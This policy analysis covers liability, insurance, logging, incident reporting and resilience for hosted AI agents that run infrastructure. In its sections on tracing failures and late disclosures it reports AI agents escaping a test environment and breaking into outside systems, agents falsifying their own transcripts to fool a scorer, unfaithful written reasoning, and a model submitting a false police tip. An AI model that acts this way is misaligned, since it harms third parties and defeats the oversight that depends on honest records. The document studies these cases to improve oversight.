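Insurance has paid part of the cost of the 2024 outage. CrowdStrike has offered some customers settlements, which it calls immaterial in amount and expects its insurers to cover entirely. Its other costs, including legal and professional fees, were much larger. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* puts them at about $178 million, after insurance, over the two financial years to January 2026, and the company spent another $18 million in the following quarter.

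Customers may have trouble collecting on their own insurance. United Airlines' cyber insurer denies owing anything for the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, arguing that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

Older policies rarely mention AI, so it can be unclear whether they cover its mistakes. Some insurers are now excluding it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording in January 2026 that removes generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer could use that wording to refuse a claim from a provider whose agent contains a language model, but would have a weaker case if the agent were a pure optimiser. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted wording that excludes almost any use of AI from policies covering directors and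 professional services.

The water company could also find that neither its cyber insurance nor its property insurance covers the damage. Cyber insurance often excludes physical damage, while property insurance may exclude damage that starts with a computer fault. If a bad pump setting bursts a main, both exclusions could apply. The company should ask its insurers whether they would cover that exact event and get their answers in writing.

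Specialist insurance exists, though much of it is new. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This could suit an agent that loses accuracy as the pumps wear. Insurers have few past claims to help them price a failure that hits every customer of one provider on the same night, so they are likely to limit their total payout.

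### The cheapest way to prevent the failure

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a principle from the economics of law: the party able to prevent harm most cheaply should usually bear its cost. That party then has a financial reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm would.

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing the €12 million failure, and that thorough testing would reduce it to 0.5%. The average saving is:

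(2% − 0.5%) × €12 million = €180,000 a year

The provider can do the testing for €50,000 a year because it has the model and the engineers. The water company would have to hire specialists and build its own simulator, at €300,000 a year. Testing is worthwhile only if the provider does it, because the water company would spend more than the testing saved. If the provider had to pay for the whole failure, it would spend €50,000 to save itself €180,000.

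With a €1 million cap, testing saves the provider an average of only €15,000 a year (1.5% of €1 million), so the provider has no financial reason to spend €50,000 on it. Testing pays for itself only if the cap is above about €3.3 million. A cap equal to one year's fees, €250,000, would reduce the saving to €3,750.

The companies could fix this by agreement. If the water company has to pay for everything above the cap, testing saves it €165,000 a year, so both companies would gain if it paid the provider, say, €60,000 to do the tests. The water company would need to see the results, because once paid, the provider would still have little reason to test thoroughly.

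This bargain can fail if customers bear their own losses. Excluding the customers' €9 million in losses, the failure costs the two companies only €3 million between them. Testing then saves them €45,000 a year in total, which is less than its cost, so no price would suit both. The tests would also save the customers an average of €135,000 a year, but they are not part of the negotiation. A rule that made the water company pay its customers even €400,000 after such a failure would make testing worthwhile for the companies.

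A provider with many customers has more reason to test. If one €50,000 test protected 25 similar water companies whose failures were independent, it would save the provider €375,000 a year, even with a €1 million cap in each contract. The cap therefore most discourages testing that helps only one customer, such as checking how the agent handles one company's ageing main. But if a single bad update caused all 25 failures at once, a provider with only €2 million could lose no more than that, so testing would save it only €30,000 a year, regardless of the contract terms.

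Providers also care about their reputation and legal bills. CrowdStrike's expenses from the outage are many times the amount it says it could owe Delta. Its share price fell by 44%, according to NBC Philadelphia, but largely recovered within months, and Delta kept using the software. Reputation is an incentive, but probably a weak one when changing supplier is difficult.

The party that could have prevented the damage most cheaply also differs from one failure to the next. If a new pressure switch costs €4,000 and would have saved the main, the water company should have bought it. If Delta is right that testing on one computer would have revealed the fault, CrowdStrike may have been best placed to catch the faulty update, while Delta was best placed to shorten its own recovery. Full compensation would give the operator less reason to maintain its pressure switches and fallback controls. The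 contract could therefore set a high cap on the provider's liability for failures of testing and updating, and reduce what the provider pays where the operator neglected equipment or ignored an alarm.

### If nobody could have predicted it

The cheapest-preventer argument is about incentives and doesn't require anyone to be morally at fault. In "The responsibility gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make blame hard to assign. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do, but a machine that keeps learning can follow rules that its makers did not write and cannot foresee. Matthias noted that some methods, such as reinforcement learning, require the machine to make mistakes while in use. If nobody has enough control over the result, it seems unfair to blame anyone, but society is uncomfortable when nobody answers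 for harm.

The cooling agent that Luo and colleagues tested is close to what Matthias had in mind, because it was designed to try less certain settings 5% of the time. Its engineers could not have predicted each choice, but they chose the 5%, set the limits and decided when conventional control would take over. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough for cases like this. Someone who releases a machine knowing that it will behave unpredictably can be responsible for taking that risk.

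Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps, with organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones. Responsibility includes taking blame for past mistakes, explaining decisions to the people they affect, and taking care to prevent the next failure. A fair inquiry into the water company's burst main might find nobody who deserves blame, but the company would still owe residents an explanation and should still repair the tests.

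Matthias's argument is more convincing for blame than for compensation, because a law can make a company pay without finding it at fault. The EU directive does this for learning software. Under its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. With most hosted agents, the practical difficulty is likely to be that several companies each contributed a small error, as when an outdated pressure limit and an optimistic prediction together lead to a burst pipe.

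### One company for the public to sue

Nuclear law deals with multiple suppliers by making one company liable to the public. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for accident damage even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Injured people normally cannot sue the supplier. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and most countries limit the total it has to pay. The operator can usually recover money only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who caused the damage deliberately. The EU's product liability directive excludes nuclear accidents that such conventions cover.

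Lawyers call this channelling. It spares victims from working out which of hundreds of suppliers made the mistake, and it lets insurers put all their money behind one policy for each plant. It also persuaded companies to supply reactors when one accident could have bankrupted them. India's 2010 liability law gave operators wider rights to recover from suppliers of defective equipment, and American and French companies built no reactors there under it.

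Channelling would help the water company's residents, who know which company supplies their water but have probably never heard of the provider. It would also fit the rule that the operator answers to the regulator. But copying it in full would remove the provider's financial reason to test. The water company would bear the whole loss, and the provider would test only if the water company paid it to. The water company would not spend €300,000 on tests that save €180,000. Nuclear regulators reduce this problem by inspecting plants closely and demanding strict quality control from suppliers, but few providers of hosted agents face anything comparable.

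A better rule for hosted agents would let injured people recover all their losses from the operator and keep their right to sue the provider. The operator could then recover from the provider for failures that the provider could have prevented at a lower cost than the operator. In the example, this requires a cap of at least €3.4 million and enough insurance for the provider to pay that amount.

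## How are failures detected, reported and traced?

People discover an agent's failure through an alarm, a customer's complaint or a later search of the records. They must then work out what information the agent had, what it chose and what the equipment did. With a hosted agent, the operator and the provider each hold part of the evidence, so usually neither can explain a failure alone. Any claim for compensation will depend on the same evidence.

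Operators may be poorly prepared to trace failures. An expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to establish afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's opinion, so the true proportion is uncertain.

### What the records must contain

To reconstruct one decision by the water company's agent, an investigator would need these records:

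| Record | Who normally holds it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Readings as the station sent them | Operator | Whether the sensors were working |
| Readings as the agent used them, with filled gaps marked | Provider | Whether the agent had correct information |
| Versions of the model, scores and software, and of the prompt if there is a language model | Provider, model supplier | Which agent made the decision |
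| Action limits in force at the time | Both | Whether a limit was wrong or missing |
| Calls to other software, and the answers | Provider | Whether a bad forecast or price misled the agent |
| The agent's predictions and its next-best options | Provider | Why it preferred this setting |
| The command as sent and as received | Both | Whether anything changed or delayed it |
| The local controller's response and the pump's actual speed | Operator | Whether the equipment obeyed |
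| Overrides, silenced alarms and changed settings | Both | What people did |

If the agent is an optimiser, the provider can often replay a decision exactly, because the same readings, software version and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) should produce the same command. The provider then doesn't have to store every option the agent considered, which at 100,000 options per five-minute cycle would be 28.8 million a day.

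Replay is less dependable with a language model. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on models whose answers can vary. The provider should keep the text the model produced, since a later run may produce different text, or may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

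The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners treats accountability as a separate category of risk. In its example of a system that approves payments or updates records, one agent plans, another retrieves information and another acts. When the result is wrong, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to tell which component caused the error. The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, readable records of the tools they use, and monitoring of internal processes as well as inputs and outputs.

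They also warn that such logs can become so large and repetitive that people struggle to find anything useful in them. This is a bigger problem for language models than for pump control, because the water company's agent issues only about 4.2 million settings a year, few enough to store on a phone.

According to the same guidance, agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. These controls do not stop one of the provider's employees from altering an embarrassing entry. The provider could guard against that by sending the water company a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the log. The company could then check the log for changes without holding the provider's confidential data.

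### Two accurate logs, two wrong conclusions

Suppose an alarm sounds at 02:00 because the tank at station 7 has fallen to 2 metres, and staff start the pump by hand. In the morning, both companies ask why the agent had left the pump off. The water company's log records a level of 2.1 metres and falling when the agent made its last decision, so the company concludes that the agent ignored a low tank. The provider's log records 2.8 metres, high enough to wait for cheaper electricity, so the provider concludes that the agent worked properly.

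Both logs are accurate. At 01:00 a fault in the water company's gateway stopped it from forwarding this one reading, and the provider's software kept using the last value it had received. The software's time limit for reusing a value was one hour, which was too long for this tank. Investigators can discover this only by comparing what the gateway sent with what the provider received. The water company then needs to repair its gateway, and the provider needs to shorten the time limit.

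Investigators can also get the order of events wrong if a clock is inaccurate. Suppose a pressure logger records a main bursting at 02:03:10, and a gateway whose clock is 90 seconds fast records a command to start a second pump at 02:04:00. The command really arrived at 02:02:30, 40 seconds before the burst, but the logs show it arriving 50 seconds after, so investigators could wrongly rule it out as the cause. Both companies should set their clocks from the same source and record any error they find. Each command also needs a number that appears in every log, so that investigators can put commands in order even if a clock drifts. The pressure logger has to take many readings a second, because a surge can come and go between readings taken five minutes apart.

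Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes the same problem in automated hiring and credit decisions, where the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The water company can at least negotiate for that evidence in its contract, for example by requiring the provider to hand over the full record of any disputed decision within 24 hours.

### Searching for failures that nobody noticed

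Some failures set off no alarm, so the companies have to look for them. One simple way is to compare the logs' totals every day. If the provider's log contains 11,520 station settings and the gateway's contains 11,470, somebody should find out what happened to the other 50.

A search can still miss failures that are in the logs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of its models' actions, for cases in which a model had broken into real systems during a security test, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

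The fourth case had happened in January. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU AI Act, might already have deleted the evidence. Keeping a hosted agent's logs for several years would be safer, particularly because injured residents can take that long to sue.

### The agent's own explanation

A language model can write out reasons for its decisions, but those reasons are also model output and may not describe the computation that produced the command. Investigators may mistakenly treat them like a witness's account.

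In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume that they do.

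The transcript may also be unreliable. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports METR's finding that the agents had looked for ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications. All were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

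An explanation that looks sincere can still be incomplete. In the cases Anthropic examined, its models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked the systems when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that they were real. The belief that nothing was real therefore did not fully explain the model's behavior.

An agent's written reasoning is more useful for detecting a failure than for proving its cause. OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach if the monitoring had been running. An engineer loses some time to a false alert but could make the wrong repair because of a false explanation. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore advise organisations to check agents' reports against system logs and to flag differences between what agents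 say they intend and what they do.

The water company's provider could test the agent's stated reasons by experiment. If the stated reason for leaving a pump off is that the tank was at 2.8 metres, engineers can replay the decision with the tank at 1.5 metres. If the pump stays off, the tank level was not the real reason, or not the only one.

### How soon must somebody report it?

Once a company knows about a serious failure, it may have only hours to report it.

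| Rule | Who reports | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk agent | Awareness of a serious incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for most others |
| NIS2 | Operator, and the provider if the directive covers it | Each company's awareness of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
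| US CIRCIA rule (not yet in force) | Covered infrastructure companies | Reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| NERC standard CIP-008 | Registered grid company | Decision that a cyber incident is reportable | 1 hour |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Company responsible for the asset | Awareness of a cyber incident | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours |
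| Britain's 2018 NIS Regulations | Operator of an essential service | Awareness of the incident | 72 hours |

The AI Act's two-day reporting deadline may seldom apply to infrastructure agents, because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible to trigger it. A town that gets its water back after two days has arguably suffered a reversible disruption. If the same failure flooded homes, the provider would have 15 days to report it.

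The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 narrows the duty further. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2, would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act and would report everything else under their sector's rules. But Article 73 grants this relief only to providers that are themselves subject to equivalent rules. A 30-person start-up that is too small to fall under NIS2 would therefore seem to have to file the full set of reports under the AI Act, while a larger competitor would not.

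When the European Commission published the draft, it expected the duty to begin in August 2026. The July amendment moved the classification of high-risk infrastructure agents to 2 December 2027, so the duty should have little practical effect on them before then. Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

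In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines, but they need a final rule to take effect. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) expected the rule as early as September. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House budget office. It was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Utilities already have other reporting deadlines. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how one cyber incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident.

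Apart from the AI Act, these rules are mainly about cybersecurity. CISA has just added details from a catalogue of attackers' techniques to its reporting form, but these are of little help in describing a failure that involved no attacker. If the water company's agent runs the tanks low because of a badly chosen penalty, nobody has broken in, and the agent had permission to send every command. NIS2 defines an incident broadly enough that a regulator might include a resulting loss of service, but the US definition depends on information systems being threatened "without lawful authority". The company might have to report the loss of supply to its water regulator without having to report the agent's mistake to anyone.

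### If the provider notices first

Suppose the provider's engineers discover at 02:00 on Monday that an intruder can alter the agent's commands, but do not tell the water company until 09:00 on Wednesday. If NIS2 covers the provider, its early warning is due by 02:00 on Tuesday. The water company has 24 hours from when it learns of the problem, so its warning is due by 09:00 on Thursday, 79 hours after the provider's discovery. The US deadline would also run from when the infrastructure company itself reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

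NIS2 requires companies, where appropriate, to tell their customers without undue delay about a significant incident that is likely to affect the service. It sets no deadline in hours, and a provider outside the directive has no such duty. The contract should therefore require the provider to telephone the control room within, say, an hour, even if its engineers do not yet know the cause. Similarly, NIS2's early warning mainly has to state whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

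Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the two-day period for reporting a serious incident involving a high-risk agent starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (here, the operator) becomes aware of it. An operator that notices the incident first must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities, but the provider's two days could begin before it is informed. Each company should record exactly when it learned of the problem and from whom. The Act allows an incomplete first report, which matters because two days will rarely be enough to compare the logs.

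### Two late disclosures in 2026

In both of the following cases, the affected organisation learned of the agent's action only because the AI company told it, although neither case involved an agent deployed to run infrastructure.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to describe what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

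Finding and recording the breach took up to 54 days, and telling the agency took at least another 29. A 24-hour reporting deadline that started when OpenAI learned of the breach could have cut about four weeks from the delay, but it would not have shortened the time before that. To detect breaches sooner, a company has to monitor its agents while they run or search their logs more often.

Australia's prime minister complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also found the timing of disclosure inadequate, along with the method. It criticised the government's procedures too, which were built for malicious attacks and not designed to recognise this kind of incident. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory,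 time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, which would cover mistakes that cybersecurity rules miss. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government is planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

In the other case, on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations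 and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

A spam filter contained the false tip, but it also hid the evidence that an AI system was sending false information. Similarly, if a pumping station's gateway rejects 300 impossible settings in one night without alerting anyone, the pumps are safe, but someone should still ask why the agent sent them. The water company has an advantage over the police and Services Australia because its provider knows whose equipment the agent controls. The contract should give a phone number that someone answers at night, not a general mailbox.

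### What would an independent investigation need?

Governments, rather than airlines or manufacturers, lead the official investigations of plane crashes. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where the accident happened normally investigates through a body independent of its aviation regulator. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built can send representatives, with the manufacturer's engineers as advisers, so investigators can draw on the manufacturer's knowledge.

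This arrangement works well when several organisations each contributed an error. After a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. Boeing's flight-control software relied on a single sensor, a repair shop had miscalibrated that sensor, and the crew of the previous flight had left important details out of their report. An inquiry by any one of these companies might have ended once it found the others' mistakes.

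An investigator of a hosted agent would first need the power to preserve evidence, because an agent that retrains every night may have changed before the investigation begins. Article 73 of the AI Act partly deals with this for high-risk agents by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. For other agents, the operator would need a contract term that makes the provider save the exact version, its data and its logs as soon as either company reports a failure.

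Investigators would then need to run that saved version themselves, with the readings from the night in question and with altered ones. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, but METR could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers had no access to the model either. Investigators who have only transcripts cannot test how the model would respond to different inputs.

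Investigators would also need the agent's scores, its training and test records, and interviews with the engineers who approved the last update. Records from the provider's other customers could show whether the same version had caused near misses elsewhere, though those customers would want their names and network details kept confidential. If the agent uses another company's model, the investigators' powers must also cover that company, which may be in another country.

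Companies will be more open with investigators if their answers cannot easily be used against them in court. In the United States, claimants in a damages case cannot use accident investigators' conclusions about probable cause, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule would let a provider admit a design mistake to investigators while still giving injured residents access to the logs.

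Australia's Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) provides for a Cyber Incident Review Board with some of these features. The Act contains provisions on the board's independence and on the use in court of information that companies give it. But the board reviews cybersecurity incidents, so an unintentional error by a pumping agent could fall outside its remit. It also begins its reviews after the immediate response is over, which may be too late to preserve the version of the agent that failed.

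A government could reserve full investigations for failures that leave many people without an essential service, or that involve the same agent at more than one operator. Fully investigating every burst water main would cost more than it was worth. Near misses that involve the same agent at more than one operator also deserve attention, even if nobody lost their supply, because an operator investigating alone cannot tell that others share the fault.

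## What if the provider fails or withdraws the service?

A hosted agent can become unavailable for a few hours, for weeks, or permanently if its provider goes bankrupt. Each time, the water company's pumps revert to the old tank-level rules, and the company has to know how long it can operate that way. A faulty update is more dangerous, because the agent keeps running and can send wrong commands to all of the provider's customers at once.

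### A night without the cloud

Starting late on 19 October 2025, a fault disrupted AWS's data centres in northern Virginia for about fourteen and a half hours, according to the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

Other programs find AWS's DynamoDB database through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One AWS program plans the directory entries, and three identical programs apply the plans, running separately in case one fails. That night, one of the three was running slowly and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database with no address. The software could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it.

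The database was back within three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers had such a backlog that it could not make progress, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Starting new servers remained unreliable until the next afternoon.

The effect on a hosted agent would have depended on details that customers seldom know. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, so an agent on one of them might not have missed a cycle. An agent that kept its tank readings in DynamoDB would have lost access to them for almost three hours, or about 34 cycles. One that started extra servers for its calculations could have had trouble for most of the outage. Running in another region gave only partial protection, because some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to AWS's control panel. A provider whose recovery plan begins with logging in to AWS therefore needs a second way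 to get access. Customers also couldn't open support cases for almost three hours.

It is unclear whether the AWS outage affected any infrastructure operator's equipment. AWS names no customers, and the examples in ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) are Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. Customers of several British banks also had trouble logging in. The outage is good evidence of how a cloud service fails, but not of harm to power or water supplies. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage started a debate among engineers about spreading services over several regions or leaving the public cloud.

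For the water company, either precaution might cost more than the outage. If the agent saves €600,000 a year on electricity, losing it for fourteen and a half hours costs about €1,000, provided the tank-level rules work.

### Nineteen days without a model

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order covering its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

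In practice, everyone lost access, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws.

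The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for others.

The models had been on the market for only three days, so probably no infrastructure agent depended on them. A similar order against a model that had been in use for two years could stop many agents on the same evening.

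If the provider had built the water company's agent on Fable 5, the pumps would have gone back to the tank-level rules when the model became unavailable. The provider could have connected another model that night, but the result would have been a different agent that nobody had tested on these pumps. Engineers could not have run the old and new versions side by side for the usual two weeks, because the old version no longer worked. They could only have compared the new agent's choices with recorded ones, then tried it at a few stations. They might barely have finished when Fable 5 came back.

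The model was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and the service passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the filter mistook a question about pump-control software for an attempted cyberattack, the agent might switch models between choosing settings at 02:00 and choosing them again at 02:05. The provider would therefore have to retest the agent before restoring it.

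A pure optimiser would have kept running unaffected throughout. If a language model only turned typed requests into instructions for the optimiser, the agent would still have worked, and staff would have lost only the convenience of typing requests to it.

The water company would lose about €31,000 in savings over nineteen days. The consequences are much worse if the company relies on the agent to protect an ageing main, because without the agent it would have to lower the pressure for everyone on that pipe, perhaps during a summer heatwave.

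Buyers can't easily judge how likely another withdrawal is. The government has not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Writing in Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Ten days before the directive, an executive order had set up government reviews of new models, lasting up to 30 days. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes these reviews as officially voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the details in August but kept them private (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

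The next order might also affect customers unequally. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Once a model supplier can check nationality, it can obey a similar order by cutting off a water company in Portugal but not one in Texas. These controls would therefore reduce the risk for American operators but not for foreign ones.

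### When the provider goes bankrupt

When a service goes down or the provider withdraws a model, the provider's engineers are still there to restore the service. If the provider goes bankrupt, they may leave within days, and the cloud host may switch off the servers once the provider stops paying its bills. Whoever takes over the company must act in its creditors' interests, which can mean running the service only for customers who pay more.

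The British company 2e2, which ran data centres for other organisations, collapsed in 2013. Its administrators asked the data-centre customers for almost £1 million between them to keep the computers on, and warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks. A water company in that position would have to decide within hours whether to pay, probably without knowing whether the other customers would.

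The company gets some warning of a provider's bankruptcy, but not of a secret government order. If the provider files its accounts late, loses engineers or responds slowly to support requests, the company has reason to rehearse running without the agent.

### One wrong instruction, 4,000 megawatts

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables or misdirects many installations at once. Hosted agents are prone to such failures because many customers share the same software. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage affected Delta and thousands of other organisations for this reason.

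Suppose one provider controls 80 grid batteries in continental Europe for 80 different owners, and each battery can charge or discharge at 50 megawatts (MW). The batteries are idle when a faulty update tells all of them to charge at full power. Demand on the grid jumps by:

80 × 50 MW = 4,000 MW

Europe's transmission grid companies keep frequency containment reserves for sudden imbalances. These are power plants, batteries and other equipment that adjust automatically, typically within 30 seconds, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the companies' association. The companies have traditionally sized the reserves for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW in either direction, as ARERA's *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025) confirms. The shares that ENTSO-E lists for 2025 add up to about 3,160 MW, so the imbalance from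 the faulty update would exceed the reserves by about 840 MW.

The result could be worse if the batteries were discharging when the fault occurred. A battery that switches from full discharge to full charge changes the balance by 100 MW, so 31 of them would exceed 3,000 MW. Some of the 80 might also be part of the reserve, in which case the same fault would reduce the reserve just when the grid needed it. Exceeding the reserve does not automatically cause a blackout, because the grid companies have further defences, including disconnecting customers.

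Eighty independent faults would almost never coincide. Reliability engineers describe the difference with a number called β, the share of one unit's failures that come from a cause common to all the units:

joint failures per year = β × failures per unit per year

If each battery received a badly wrong instruction once a year and β were 5%, all 80 would go wrong together once every 20 years on average. Under the grid companies' newer sizing method, there should be too little reserve no more than once in 20 years, so this provider alone could account for all the shortfalls the method allows.

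The newer method became part of the grid companies' agreement in December 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*. It starts with 3,000 MW and adds 100 MW at a time until a simulation of at least 200 years meets the target. The simulation includes equipment outages, regular swings when market schedules change, and longer deviations based on past records. An error that misdirects 80 healthy batteries does not fit well into any of these categories.

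The method might also fail to cover a slower error. In ENTSO-E's *35rd System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (SO ESC) Minutes* (2025), two industry representatives said that generation can now disappear in steps or over a few minutes, and one objected that the sizing does not account for this. The chair replied that the point should be considered in the next revision of the EU's rules. An agent that made its mistake over three five-minute cycles would cause that kind of loss.

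### Who can see the exposure?

Each battery owner in the example sees only its own 50 MW contract, which is too small to threaten a continental grid. The local grid company can see the battery but has no particular reason to know who hosts its software. If the batteries are in six countries, no national regulator sees the total either.

Only the provider can work out the total exposure across all 80 contracts, and it has little reason to publish the figure. It may also not know which suppliers it shares with other providers. Three competing providers might rent servers in the same AWS region or buy the same electricity price forecast, so an owner who switched between them would still depend on that region or forecast.

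A public authority could ask each operator to register its provider, its cloud host and region, its model supplier if there is one, and the megawatts or people that would be affected if the service failed. The authority could then add up how much depends on the same provider, host or model supplier. New York's inventory of utility AI would come close to this if it included these details. An attacker could use the register to find where one break-in would do the most damage, so the authority would have to keep it confidential and publish only totals.

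### What the remedies cost

The costs below are for the invented water company, which pays €250,000 a year for an agent that saves it €600,000. The standby and escrow prices are assumptions.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Cost per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff run ten stations by hand for one eight-hour shift a week | Long withdrawal, bankruptcy | €7,000 in lost savings | Most practice shifts are uneventful |
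| The company disconnects the agent everywhere for a day, four times a year | Any stoppage | €6,600 in lost savings, plus staff time | A day reveals little about a month |
| A second provider stands by | Long withdrawal, bankruptcy | €125,000 | Both may depend on one cloud host or model |
| The provider staggers updates | Faulty update | No fee, but security fixes arrive later | Bad data can still reach every customer at once |
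| A third party holds the software in escrow | Bankruptcy | €15,000, with a yearly test | Somebody must know how to run it |
| The contract sets exit terms | Withdrawal, bankruptcy | Legal fees and probably a higher price | A bankrupt provider may not honour them |

The company can carry out the two cheapest remedies without outside help. First, it should test reconnecting the agent as well as stopping it, since AWS's longest delays came after engineers had repaired the original fault. Second, it should run at least one test during a dry, hot week. If that seems too dangerous, its fallback control is inadequate.

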